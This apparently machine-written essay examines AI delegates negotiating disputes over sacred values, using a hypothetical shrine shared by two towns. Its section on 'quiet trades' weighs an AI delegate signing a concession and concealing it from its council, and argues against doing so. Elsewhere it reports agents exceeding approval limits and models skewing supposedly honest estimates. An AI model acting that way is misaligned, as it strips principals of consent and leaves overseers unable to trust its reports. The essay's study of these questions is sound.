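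The results about refunds probably apply best to explicit rules. Most of the models kept to a stated limit nearly all the time, so a delegate told never to cede ground on the hill would probably turn down an open offer to buy the terrace. The results apply less well to the unwritten parts of a sacred value. In the research on cultural taboos, models often broke taboos they recognised if the request looked innocent. The rates at which agents broke price limits may therefore greatly understate the risk that a delegate would accept a clause whose wording disguises harm to the shrine.

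Breaches also differ in seriousness. A failure rate of 1 percent could be excellent for refunds, since a consumer who uses an agent for a hundred of them can tolerate one that comes out slightly too low. The same rate could be unacceptable for the hill, because the eastern town has only one cemetery.

In Liu's benchmark, the simple program that kept its limit secret captured an average of 70 percent of the available gain. When one added sentence revealed the limit, the program captured nothing, because the opponent offered exactly the limit and held firm. Liu points out that current AI negotiators often fail to exploit such information, so this is a worst case. Disclosure may also do less harm when the limit is a sacred value. The council has no reason to hide that it will never sell the terrace, and according to Schelling's argument, it may gain by making that known. But it does need to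 hide any exception, such as a willingness to reconsider if the western town grants recognition.

Asking for approval is also harder when the issue is sacred. Liu's simulated principal answered every question immediately and consistently, and each question took one turn. The eastern council might take weeks to answer and might split evenly, and some members would be insulted that the delegate had asked.

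### Could a quiet trade be justified?

That reluctance is part of the case for quiet trades. Suppose the western town offers to end the raids in exchange for the terrace, and the offer expires at midnight. The delegate can't reach the council, so it signs. If the councillors would have refused at first but endorsed the swap on reflection, the delegate has followed their considered judgement and spared them a choice that some would find shameful even to consider. And if Baron and Spranca are right that people care about whether they take part in a forbidden transaction, a council that knew nothing might feel that it had done nothing wrong.

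The case against starts from the difference between serving someone's interests and having their permission. Agency law treats these as separate duties, and so does Liu's benchmark. An agent that agreed to an amount in the "ask me first" range without asking committed a breach, even though its principal would have said yes. In 29 percent of the agreements that involved a breach, the principal still got a better deal than the limit required, although the agent had acted without permission.

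For a sacred value, who makes the decision may matter as much as the result. The eastern town wants both to keep the terrace and to decide what happens to it. The argument about clean hands also fails, because the delegate signs in the council's name and binds the town, so the council has taken part in the transaction without knowing it. If the delegate then keeps quiet, it also fails in its duty of candour, and the council may go on promising pilgrims a campsite it no longer controls.

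Even someone who cares only about results should doubt that a delegate can tell which trades its principal would later endorse. Agents that had talked to people for five minutes predicted their taste in books only somewhat better than chance. Other models shifted supposedly honest estimates to favour the causes they preferred. If a delegate may make trades without telling its principal whenever it expects later approval, it will also make some that the principal would reject.

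The council could tell its delegate in advance to settle the dispute over the hill as it thinks best and not to report how. That would give the delegate authority and mostly remove the objection that it was disobeying the council. But the council also acts for the townspeople, some of whose parents are buried in the cemetery, and they may never have given it the right to choose not to know.

Less drastically, two trusted councillors could hear such offers in confidence, so that the others would not have to weigh the terrace against anything. If an offer expires at midnight, the delegate could sign a provisional agreement that lapses unless the council ratifies it within two days. The western town might refuse, since it would have to stop the raids before knowing whether it would get the terrace.

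## Does a symbolic concession still work when a machine makes it?

The western town's delegate could send the eastern town's delegate a perfectly worded apology for shelling the cemetery. But nobody in the western town would have written it, and perhaps nobody there would even know about it. This suggests an argument against leaving such disputes entirely to AI delegates:

- Symbolic concessions ease disputes over sacred values.
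- They do so because people with something to lose make them sincerely and in public.
- A machine has nothing to lose, and its statements are neither sincere nor a public act by anyone.
- A principal who leaves everything to an AI delegate therefore gives up one of the few ways to settle such a dispute.

No experiment has tested the whole argument. The research on AI apologies and AI sympathy involves games, a customer complaint and personal messages, so applying it to a dispute over a holy place is an inference.

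### What leaders want from a gesture

In the surveys by Ginges and colleagues, symbolic concessions made absolutists less angry about a deal. Atran and Axelrod's team interviewed leaders of Hamas, its rival Fatah, and Israel in February and March 2007 to learn whether they would react the same way. The leaders responded much as their publics had, except that they treated a symbolic concession as a condition for opening serious talks, not as enough for a deal.

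Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return, and did so more emphatically when the offer included American money for rebuilding. He called an apology important "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had also lost houses and land. Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, was willing to consider a two-state solution if all the main Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. But he also wanted a border that kept Israel's main airport out of missile range, and proof that the factions meant what they said, such as new textbooks.

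These were only interviews, and politicians don't always sign what they say they would consider, but Atran and Axelrod's historical cases involve real decisions. In 1951 Israel desperately needed money but refused to discuss compensation from West Germany until the Germans publicly declared contrition for the murder and suffering of Jews. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did so in parliament that September, and reparations followed. In 1977 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, went to Jerusalem to pray at the Al-Aqsa mosque and address the Israeli parliament. Sadat wrote that Egyptians had regarded Israel as taboo, behind a "huge wall of suspicion, fear, hate and misunderstanding". He broke that taboo by going in person, although an envoy could have delivered the same speech.

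Atran and Axelrod chose these cases to illustrate their view, so the cases show that gestures can help make a settlement possible, but not how often they do. The western town's apology might similarly persuade the eastern council to negotiate without settling who gets the terrace.

### Cost, sincerity and an audience

Signalling models explain why an apology may have to cost something to be believed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good relations are worth 10 units to a western town that regrets the shelling. They are worth only 4 to one that plans to shell the cemetery again, because it would soon lose the goodwill. If apologising costs the town's leaders 6 units in pride and votes, only the regretful town will do it. If it costs 1, both will, and the eastern town learns nothing. In general, an apology that costs *k* is informative when

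*v* < *k* < *V*,

where *V* is what good relations are worth to a regretful town and *v* what they are worth to an unrepentant one.

Experiments on people fit this idea. Szanton et al. (2025) report that people judge an apology as more sincere when the wrongdoer sacrifices something to make it, and that pairing remorse with concrete reparation is one way to show the remorse is genuine.

In the model, the town bears the loss from apologising, whoever speaks for it, so an apology can still work even though a delegate can produce a thousand of them with almost no effort. If the western council has to publish the apology under its own seal and face its voters, the town still stands to lose the 6 units. But the council might disown the statement as a software error. If it has an even chance of doing so without penalty, the expected loss falls to 3 units, and the unrepentant town will apologise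 too.

History also suggests that a symbolic gesture can work when the giver gives up little and can fail when the giver gives up a lot. When American table tennis players repeatedly lost matches in China in 1971, the United States gave up very little, because few Americans cared about the game. But table tennis was a matter of national prestige in China, and Atran and Axelrod count the matches among the causes of the breakthrough between the two countries. By contrast, American aid after the 2005 earthquake in Kashmir was expensive, but many villagers saw the military helicopters and agency signs as an attempt to buy their support. They praised the hundreds of Cuban doctors who had treated patients in remote villages and left without speeches or signs.

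A gesture can also work without being fully sincere. Adenauer claimed in his speech that the great majority of Germans had abhorred the crimes, although most had at least acquiesced in them. Atran and Axelrod call the speech half-hearted. But an apology can fail if it is openly evasive. In 2004 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, apologised for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq but blamed a few wayward soldiers, and many people in the Arab and Muslim world angrily dismissed the apology. China dismissed Japan's repeated apologies for the Second World War when the Japanese prime minister visited a shrine that honours convicted war criminals among the dead.

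The second premise of the argument is therefore too strict. Recipients seem to care more about whether the other side accepts responsibility and acts accordingly than about whether the speaker suffers or feels deep remorse. A delegate can't accept responsibility for a town by itself, but it might help the town accept it.

### How people react to a machine's sympathy

People value the same words less when they think a machine produced them. In the first study in Rubin and colleagues' *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), 725 people described a recent emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply. An AI system wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs.

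*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) reports that in the original study, participants who believed a person had replied rated the reply's empathy 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who knew it came from AI. If the ratings were bell-shaped, the average participant in the first group gave a higher rating than about 63 percent of the second group. The difference in how much warmth, energy and trust participants felt was 0.43 standard deviations. Zhao repeated the study as a class project with a newer model and 272 usable participants, and found differences of 0.47 for empathy and 0.37 for those feelings.

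These effects are moderate. In Zhao's version, replies labelled as AI had an average empathy rating of 8.5 out of 10, compared with 9.2 for those labelled as human, so people still liked the machine's replies. But the label mattered most for the qualities an apology needs. It did not significantly affect whether participants felt understood, though it did affect whether they thought the writer shared their feelings and cared about them. Rubin and colleagues likewise found effects mainly in replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

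Studies of other messages had similar results. Lim, Hong and Schneider (2025), in *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness*, showed 464 people a company's apology for a crisis. Participants found it less sincere, and felt more negative about it, when they thought AI had written it. Dorigoni and Giardino (2025), in *The illusion of empathy*, had people evaluate messages about a birth or a terminal illness before and after learning whether they came from a close friend, a florist, Google or ChatGPT. Ratings of authenticity and respect fell most for ChatGPT, but they also fell for other distant sources. So part of the problem may be that the writer has no relationship with the recipient, which would also be true of a hired speechwriter.

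Some evidence points the other way. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* finds that people rate AI's language as more empathic than humans' when they don't know its source. In an experiment described in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, participants felt equally heard by AI and by people when the responses were accurately labeled, presumably because AI's better wording made up for its label. Even so, people prefer empathy from humans when they have a choice, as the title of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* indicates.

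In most of these studies, strangers or companies offered comfort or managed a crisis, and nobody had to give up anything in return. An eastern councillor whose parents are buried in the shelled cemetery might mind the AI label far more than these participants did, or might care only whether the western town had accepted responsibility.

### Words that a person adopts

An AI system can play very different roles in an apology. The western delegate might apologise without telling its council. The council might authorise a statement that the delegate sends. Or the mayor might stand in the cemetery and read out a text that an AI system drafted. The argument against machine apologies is strongest when no person has endorsed the words, and much weaker when the mayor has adopted them, since politicians often read speeches that someone else wrote.

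Japan's attempt to compensate women whom its army had forced into sexual slavery shows what can go wrong when it is unclear who is apologising. In 1995 Japan set up a fund to pay the survivors, but the government stressed that the money came from citizens and not from the state. Atran and Axelrod recount that the governments of Taiwan and South Korea rejected the payments and accused Japan of failing to take clear moral responsibility. Everyone involved was human, but the state, which the survivors held responsible, had distanced itself from the payments. A council that stayed silent while its delegate apologised would be distancing itself in much the same way.

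Using AI may make the words less effective, even if a mayor adopts them. Rubin and colleagues found that participants who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply rated it as less empathic. Zhao's smaller study found a tendency in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

University of Michigan researchers found that people tended to assume a person had written a personal message unless told otherwise, and that frequent users of AI were no more suspicious than others. The western mayor could therefore probably pass off an AI-drafted apology as unaided. But if the two towns negotiate through AI systems, everyone already knows that a machine may have drafted the text, and hiding its role could discredit the apology later if it came out. The mayor might do better to admit that the delegates prepared the wording and then add something only a person could,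 such as a memory of the night of the shelling.

### When machines apologise to each other

If the towns' delegates do exchange apologies, the eastern delegate has to judge what the western one's apology is worth. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether models that apologise then behave better. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. In one version, each player receives 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer receives none and the other player receives 10.

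The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round had supposedly gone. Each copy could then apologise in up to 30 words. After seeing the other's message, it chose whether to cooperate in one more round.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised after betraying a cooperative partner, and then cooperated at least 96 percent of the time. After betraying a partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73 percent of the time if it had apologised and 41 percent if it had not. Mistral Large 3's apologies were harder to interpret, because it often apologised after its partner had betrayed it. All 30 of its trials in which the models knew only the latest round ended in mutual betrayal.

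In a second experiment, a model could attach compensation to its apology by taking on some of the other side's penalty points. The table shows what happened after one side betrayed the other. The last three columns cover only the trials in which the betrayer gave compensation.

| Model | Paid compensation | Apologiser then cooperated | Recipient then cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
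| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

The signalling model predicts that an apology is more trustworthy when the apologiser gives something up to make it. Claude's results showed the opposite, with both sides cooperating in 9 of the 16 trials in which it apologised without giving up points. The sample is small, and the models chose whether to give up points, so doing so may not have caused the difference. The points were also only figures in a prompt and didn't affect any later score. Giving them up was no real loss to anyone, so it couldn't distinguish the regretful from the unrepentant, and a delegate's apology has roughly the same problem.

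How delegates respond to apologies matters just as much for the towns. When apologies were free, Gemini cooperated 99 percent of the time after apologising for a betrayal, but the copy that received the apology cooperated only 46 percent of the time. That caution may be sensible in a game where a player can lose 10 points by trusting a betrayer. But a delegate that discounts every apology would discount sincere ones too, hardening the position of a council that would have welcomed them. The eastern council can avoid this by telling its delegate to pass on any apology instead of judging it.

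### The apology as a bargaining chip

The closest comparison of people and models in a dispute that involves an apology uses a role-play about a basketball jersey. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of these disputes, in which a buyer who ordered a jersey for a sick nephew says the wrong one arrived, and the seller denies it. Each has posted a nasty review of the other, and they bargain by text over a refund, the reviews and who should apologise.

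Before the talks, each person divided 100 points among the issues according to how much they cared about each, and the points they earned determined a bonus of up to $3. A buyer might put 70 points on the refund and 30 on receiving an apology. A partial refund counted as half, so it would earn this buyer 35 points, more than the apology would. The scoring made an apology worth a set amount of refund, whether or not the apology was sincere.

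Despite the bonus, about 18 percent of the human disputes ended in impasse, compared with 3.5 percent in a similar deal-making exercise. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of these disputes, in which the seller demands an apology and the buyer refuses, having done nothing wrong. The two exchange threats until the seller walks away. Disputes failed 33 percent of the time among the most frustrated participants and 6 percent of the time among the least frustrated.

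Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, had each of four models play both sides of a dispute 250 times and compared the results with 248 human disputes. One side walked away in 13 percent of the human disputes, none of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, 18 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's, 22 percent of GPT-4.1's and 53 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The researchers didn't count how often the models offered, demanded or traded an apology. Apologies can't be picked out from their analysis of strategy either, because it puts "I'm sorry" in a leftover category with "thank you".

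Two of the printed dialogues show models haggling over an apology. In a dispute between two copies of Claude, the buyer gives up the refund and insists on an apology. The seller replies that it can't apologise for delivering what it advertised. A few exchanges later it agrees to apologise if the buyer removes the bad review, but maintains that the jersey was as advertised. The deal then records the apology as one entry in a form, and the conversation ends without the seller apologising for what it wrote. In a dispute between two copies of GPT-4.1, the seller demands an apology almost to the end, then drops the demand to close the deal.

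Two dialogues can't show how common this is, and people in the same role-play also treat apologies as something to trade. In a follow-up, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave an apology more weight for agents with more agreeable personalities, copying a pattern in the human data. Because the researchers set that weight, the study doesn't show how much models value an apology on their own. The more agreeable agents earned lower scores with all three models tested, whereas no personality trait predicted people's scores. A council that asks for a gracious delegate may therefore get worse terms elsewhere in the deal.

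Bargaining over an apology doesn't necessarily make it worthless. West Germany and Israel negotiated over Adenauer's text until both could accept it, but they were negotiating how to express a responsibility that Germany was prepared to admit. Claude's seller denied having done anything wrong and sold an apology anyway. If the western delegate denied the shelling and then offered to apologise for it in return for lower tolls, the eastern council would have good reason to feel insulted. Atran and Axelrod advise parties to apologise only for what they sincerely regret, and a delegate can follow that advice only if its principal has told it what those regrets are.

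### Finding the exchange and leaving the act to people

A delegate could still arrange a gesture that a person then performs, as human intermediaries have long done. Atran and Axelrod suggest testing an apology through back channels before making it in public, and report that the parties in Northern Ireland were willing to renounce old falsehoods about each other only after nine years of mediation. AI delegates could do some of this preparation much faster, and could try many versions of a statement without embarrassing anyone.

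Atran and Axelrod also describe several ways to reinterpret a sacred value without abandoning it, which a delegate could propose:

- **Using its ambiguity:** The United States had promised to accept nothing less than Japan's unconditional surrender, but then made clear that the Emperor could keep his title and liberty.
- **Putting one value first for now:** David Ben-Gurion, Israel's founding leader, accepted a partition without Jerusalem in order to gain a state.
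- **Moving a goal into the future:** Some Hamas leaders offered a renewable truce that would let them live alongside Israel without recognising it.
- **Dropping outdated claims:** Hamas could renounce a forged antisemitic tract that its charter cites, and Israel could distance itself from the slogan that Palestine was a land without a people.

For the hill, the delegates might propose that the eastern town keep its claim to the terrace while western pilgrims camp there for 20 years, or that each town start using the other's name for the shrine. Any ambiguity has to be deliberate, or the towns could end up with the kind of superficial agreement that Kong and colleagues saw in their trade talks.

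Two projects offer evidence that AI can find words that people on opposing sides accept. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, which drafts a group statement from members' written opinions and revises it in response to their criticism. Participants in Britain tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. In 2025, Konya and colleagues reported on a similar process involving about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. At least 84 percent on each side supported the final statements, which included demands to world leaders. But the peacebuilders already wanted peace, and endorsing a shared demand on someone else is easier than giving up one's own. In both projects, people supplied the opinions and approved the result, so the words were partly theirs.

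Having people only deliver a concession that a delegate drafted has its own risks. Drawing on his time in prison, Sadat thought that change had to begin at a deeper level than conscious thought, and he wrote that he regarded his trip as a sacred mission. A mayor who receives a finished speech from a delegate may not have changed at all, and might contradict it at the next press conference. The public may not be ready either, however quickly the speech is drafted. Israeli and Palestinian negotiators moved closer on the refugees at Taba in January 2001, when Israel was willing to express some responsibility for their suffering, but Ehud Barak was about to lose power to Ariel Sharon. Atran and Axelrod raise the possibility that the apology itself had lost Barak support, and suggest that leaders may need to prepare the public first.

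The mandates could reflect these limits by letting each delegate explore gestures, as long as it marks every draft as unapproved and never apologises in the town's name. Otherwise, the eastern council might be told to expect an apology that the western council then refuses to make, which could be worse than never raising the idea. The agreement could also make the transfer of the terrace depend on the western mayor giving the agreed speech at the cemetery. Software could check that the mayor had read every word, but the eastern town itself would have to decide whether to accept the apology.

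## Would a principal, or a nation's public, stand by a taboo trade that a machine had made?

A treaty over the hill negotiated by an AI delegate would last only if the people it binds accepted it. Families with graves in the cemetery could block the road to the terrace, priests could refuse to share the shrine, and the next council could cancel the agreement. Most of the relevant research concerns hospital managers, drivers and treaties between human governments, so applying it to AI delegates is an inference.

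### A manager who took his time

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues tested how people judge someone who merely considers a taboo trade-off. In their theory, a parent who calculates a child's monetary value has failed as a parent, even if no sale follows. They therefore predicted that people would condemn an official for thinking long and hard about a taboo trade-off, even if the official then protected the sacred value.

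In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a manager at a large hospital. In the taboo version, Robert could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save five-year-old Johnny, or spend the money on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would receive it. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it after much time and thought. The researchers combined participants' ratings of the decision into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

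| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Long and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| The money over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| One boy over the other (average) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants were almost two points more outraged when Robert saved Johnny after long thought than when he saved him at once. They condemned him for choosing the money however long he took. In the tragic version, where he had to choose between two boys, they thought better of him for agonising, whichever boy he saved.

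The experiment always paired "slow" with "difficult", so it can't show whether participants objected to how long Robert took or to his being tempted by the money. Delay and temptation usually go together in a human official, but they may not in a machine.

### Fast decisions with a long record

The eastern town's delegate might reject $40 million for the terrace in under a second, which would look like Robert's quick decision to save Johnny. But in that second it might have scored thousands of packages, and its log might show that it would have accepted $55 million. The delegate's speed would protect it from criticism if people objected only to slowness. Tetlock and colleagues' theory implies, though, that they object to the weighing itself. In that case the log would be worse than an ambassador's long silence, because it would be written evidence that the delegate had considered a trade.

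Speed could also count against the delegate when the trade is tragic. If it took only a second to give up the terrace in exchange for an end to the raids, it would resemble Robert picking one of two dying boys without hesitation. The council might therefore want its software to block any offer of money for the hill before the delegate scores it, but want the councillors to spend days publicly debating an offer to end the raids. Someone would still have to decide which kind of offer had arrived, which could be hard because many absolutists in the West Bank and Gaza reacted to a promise of peace and prosperity as they did to cash.

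The label can also be manipulated. According to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. A language model could draft a hundred such descriptions and find the one that worked best. This might help a council explain a trade it sincerely regarded as tragic, but it could equally help the council disguise a sale that the townspeople would have rejected if it had been described plainly.

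Even offers that the delegate turned down could have consequences if they became public. Participants who read that Robert had struggled with the taboo choice were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than those who read that he had found it easy, by 5.33 to 4.46 on a seven-point scale. In another experiment, liberal and conservative students who had just judged a list of taboo trades were more willing to campaign against the sale of adoption rights than those asked beforehand, with an average of about 5.6 compared with 4.4. Tetlock and colleagues say that people reaffirm a value after a threat to it, which they call moral cleansing. They acknowledge that participants may instead have concluded that the practical problem was more serious than they had thought.

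Under either explanation, a leaked log could lead eastern councillors to swear new oaths about the hill, leaving the next delegate less room to negotiate. Not everyone would react this way, since libertarian students in the same experiment were hardly bothered by the trades. A town divided like this might argue about whether the delegate had done anything wrong.

### Bodies that give no reasons

A council could try to avoid the outrage by making sure that nobody has to explain the choice. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argue that societies often do this when they allocate something like scarce medical treatment and any decision will let someone die. An official who announced a rule would have to declare whose life counted for less. A body like a jury can decide each case without giving reasons, so the society can make the choice and still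 profess that every life is beyond price.

Calabresi later illustrated this evasion with a story that Hackney (2014) retells. An evil deity offers a society a gift that will make life more enjoyable, in return for the deaths of 1,000 people a year. The bargain is appalling when stated that way, but people can live with a similar one for decades, as they do with cars, if nobody makes them see it as a trade.

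Francis (2002), in *Moral Principles and Legal Practice*, discusses a related argument by David Orentlicher that disguise can be justified when deep values conflict. For example, doctors may withhold life-sustaining treatment by calling it "futile", which suggests that it wouldn't work, instead of openly rationing care. Similarly, the treaty over the hill might transfer the terrace to a "joint drainage authority" that the western town controls.

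Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, extends the case for delegating to machines. People can deny that a choice is tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt. Passing it on may only move the suffering, as when social media companies pay moderators to look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. Danaher argues that handing a tragic choice to a machine can sometimes reduce the moral and psychological burden, even if this leaves nobody fully responsible for the result. He doesn't claim this is always desirable, and he accepts that some machines are designed in ways that increase the burden.

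A council worn down by the choice between the terrace and the raids might welcome being relieved of it. If its delegate returned only a signed treaty, the reasoning behind the decision would be partly hidden, as a jury's is. But jurors come from the community they decide for, which gives their silence a legitimacy that a purchased system lacks. Nobody can make the same twelve jurors decide a case again with one fact changed, whereas a critic with a copy of the delegate and its mandate could rerun the negotiation, raise the payment by $1 million at a time, and publish the sum at which the delegate gave up the terrace.

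The council could destroy its copy and erase the logs, but it would then lose its best means of discovering an undisclosed trade. It would need one because tested agents have often taken steps without the required approval. The western town would still have its own record of every message.

Hidden decisions can also be bad ones. When kidney dialysis was new and machines were scarce, doctors in Seattle had an anonymous group of local residents choose which patients would receive it. Critics of the "God Committee", as it became known, objected that it judged applicants by their supposed worth to society. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for the treatment of nearly everyone with kidney failure, which largely removed the need to choose. If someone exposed the choice made by the eastern town's delegate, the town couldn't remove the need to choose in the same way, because there is only one hill.

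The argument for concealment also assumes that every option involves a grave loss. But someone who sees the $40 million as a taboo trade doesn't think the council faced a tragic choice. To that person, a delegate that gives no reasons is helping the council hide a betrayal.

### Who gets the blame?

Experiments on accidents suggest that people may judge a machine more harshly than a person. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a study by Liu and Du (2022) in which 325 Chinese participants read about a fatal crash caused by either a driver or the automated system that shared control of the car. On average, participants rated the blame for the system and its manufacturer at 7.92 out of 10, compared with 7.42 for the driver. They also felt worse about the crash when the machine caused it (7.81, compared with 7.04).

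These differences are small, and the question about the machine also named its manufacturer, so some participants may have been blaming the company. But Chu and colleagues also cite a large American study by Hidalgo and colleagues (2021), whose participants judged a driverless car's actions more harmful than a human driver's identical actions.

Other studies point the opposite way. *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) found that people blamed the machine less than the human when both had erred. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) found that people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible, partly because they didn't think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive. They were also less inclined to hold the company that used it liable.

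The difference may arise because people judge competence after a crash and motive after discrimination. They may expect more competence from a machine than from a person. A taboo trade may also lead them to judge motive, since Tetlock and colleagues define moral outrage as including harsh judgements of the offender's character. If so, the eastern townspeople might be less angry with a delegate that sold the terrace than with a councillor who did, because the delegate's decision wouldn't reveal greed or disloyalty.

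Bigman and colleagues' result about companies suggests that the council might escape blame too, but this is less clear. Bartling and Fischbacher's players escaped less blame when they delegated an unfair choice to a computerised die than when they delegated it to a person. The players knew the die's odds before they chose it. A council that had tested its delegate with offers for the terrace would be in a similar position, and an investigator could find the test results.

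Even if the public assigned less blame for the trade, it might still reject the treaty. A citizen could accept that the council acted in good faith and that the machine had no bad motive, and still refuse to let western pilgrims onto the terrace.

### Treaties that legislatures must approve

States often have a formal procedure to find out whether a concession is acceptable. Putnam (1988) describes diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain both with foreigners and with their own legislators, parties and interest groups. A side's win-set is the set of agreements that its people at home would ratify if the only alternative were no agreement. A treaty can succeed only if it is in both sides' win-sets.

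Suppose that each town has an assembly of 100 members, which ratifies treaties by simple majority, and that the delegates could agree on one of three:

- **Calendar:** The eastern town keeps the whole hill, and western pilgrims get their own holy days at the shrine.
- **Apology:** The western town gets the terrace, and its mayor publicly apologises for shelling the cemetery.
- **Payment:** The western town gets the terrace and pays $40 million.

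| Treaty | Votes in the eastern assembly | Votes in the western assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 55 | 30 |
| Apology | 55 | 60 |
| Payment | 20 | 80 |

Only the apology treaty can pass in both assemblies. But if the eastern delegate's instructions give weight to money and none to apologies, it will rank the payment treaty higher. If the delegate signs the payment treaty, the eastern assembly will reject the deal. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the town breaks its word without meaning to cheat. The western town may find that hard to believe, and might be less willing to negotiate next time.

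The delegate could do as much damage by holding out for the payment treaty and never submitting the apology treaty for ratification. According to Putnam, a chief negotiator's own preferences amount to a veto, because constituents can't ratify a treaty that the negotiator doesn't submit. In 1919 about 80 percent of the American public and the Senate would probably have supported the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations. The main allies were ready to accept these reservations, but President Woodrow Wilson refused. Wilson's strong views were well known, whereas a delegate's preference might come from a scoring rule that its council regarded as a technical detail.

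A small win-set, like a stubborn delegate, can help in bargaining. American negotiators discouraged Panama from asking for more by warning that any canal treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. But if the eastern assembly required 60 votes, none of the three treaties would pass there, however well its delegate negotiated.

Instructions written in advance can have the same effect. Suppose that 45 eastern members would ratify the calendar but not the apology, 45 would ratify the apology but not the calendar, and ten would ratify either but slightly prefer the calendar. If the assembly votes on what to tell its delegate, the calendar wins by 55 to 45. The delegate then faithfully pursues a treaty that the western assembly will reject, although both assemblies would have ratified the apology. Putnam makes this point about divided governments. A delegate's mandate should therefore record every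 option the assembly would ratify, as well as the one it prefers.

An AI delegate might try to predict the votes from speeches and polls. Human negotiators have a poor record at this, and at the 1978 Bonn summit they were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics. Negotiators can instead submit a trial agreement to see whether it passes, and AI delegates could draft one with very little effort. But a trial vote on the payment treaty would reveal to the whole town that somebody had considered selling the terrace.

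### Whose signature binds a state?

Under international law, states are still expected to commit to treaties through a person. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) describes how a state designates "a person or persons" to represent it, and treats heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers as having that authority because of their office. A treaty concluded by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. On an ordinary reading, an AI system could negotiate and draft every clause, but a human representative would have to express the state's consent.

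This protects a sacred value only if the representative understands the text. A minister who signs 200 clauses on the strength of a delegate's summary could approve a taboo trade without noticing it. Under the convention, if a state has told its representative not to accept certain terms and the representative accepts them anyway, the state generally can't use that restriction to invalidate its consent. The exception is when it had notified the other side of the restriction beforehand.

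The two towns aren't states, but the rule suggests a sensible way to divide a mandate. The eastern council could tell the western town in advance that nobody has authority to make concessions over the hill unless the assembly votes for them, but keep private which concessions might persuade the assembly to agree.

### Private bargains and public claims

Secrecy could also affect whether the hill seems divisible. Two political scientists give different accounts of how territory becomes indivisible, and a private negotiation between machines would help much more under one account than under the other.

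Ron Hassner, in *War on Sacred Grounds*, emphasises religious practice. Believers treat a holy place as a whole, with fixed boundaries and no possible substitute, so negotiators can't divide it like other land. Religious leaders can sometimes change what practice allows. After militants seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca in 1979, for example, Saudi Arabia's rulers obtained a ruling from senior clerics that allowed troops to use force in the sanctuary, where violence is normally forbidden.

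Stacie Goddard, in *Uncommon Ground* (2006), emphasises how leaders justify their claims while they compete for support. They use terms that appeal to their own coalition, which can leave them unable to recognise any claim by the other side. Goddard argues that Ulster became indivisible in this way during the struggle over Irish self-rule, and that this wasn't inevitable. The leaders had chosen their words for political advantage and were then constrained by them.

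If Goddard's account applies to the hill, AI delegates could avoid the trap by bargaining in private. They have no crowds to win over, and they could explore dozens of ways of sharing the hill before either mayor declared that it had always belonged to one people. This would work best early in a dispute, before the leaders had committed themselves. It would work only if each leader could defend the final terms without contradicting what they had already said.

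If Hassner's account fits better, privacy would help less, because worshippers would still have to accept the new arrangement and a delegate has no authority to tell them what their rites permit. The towns would need to involve their clergy while the terms were still open. Priests who first heard of shared holy days from a finished treaty might reject an arrangement they could have helped to justify.

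Disclosure partway through the talks could make the hill indivisible on either account. If a newspaper obtained a draft in which the eastern delegate considers $40 million for the terrace, candidates for mayor would compete to promise that no part of the hill will ever change hands, and priests might declare the terrace as holy as the shrine. Putnam notes that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to exchange arms for hostages, but their talks collapsed as soon as the public learned of them. Publicity from the western town could do even more harm, since Putnam expects foreign pressure to backfire more often when it comes from an adversary.

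AI delegates make such a leak easier in one respect, because each side may hold a complete transcript and neither controls the other's security. The towns also can't keep the bargain secret for good if they want people to live by it. They could keep the early talks private, involve clergy and a few trusted councillors before settling the terms, and then publish the whole treaty at once. People willing to defend the treaty could then explain the apology and the reasons for the agreement to the townspeople before anyone else told them that a machine had put a price on the terrace.
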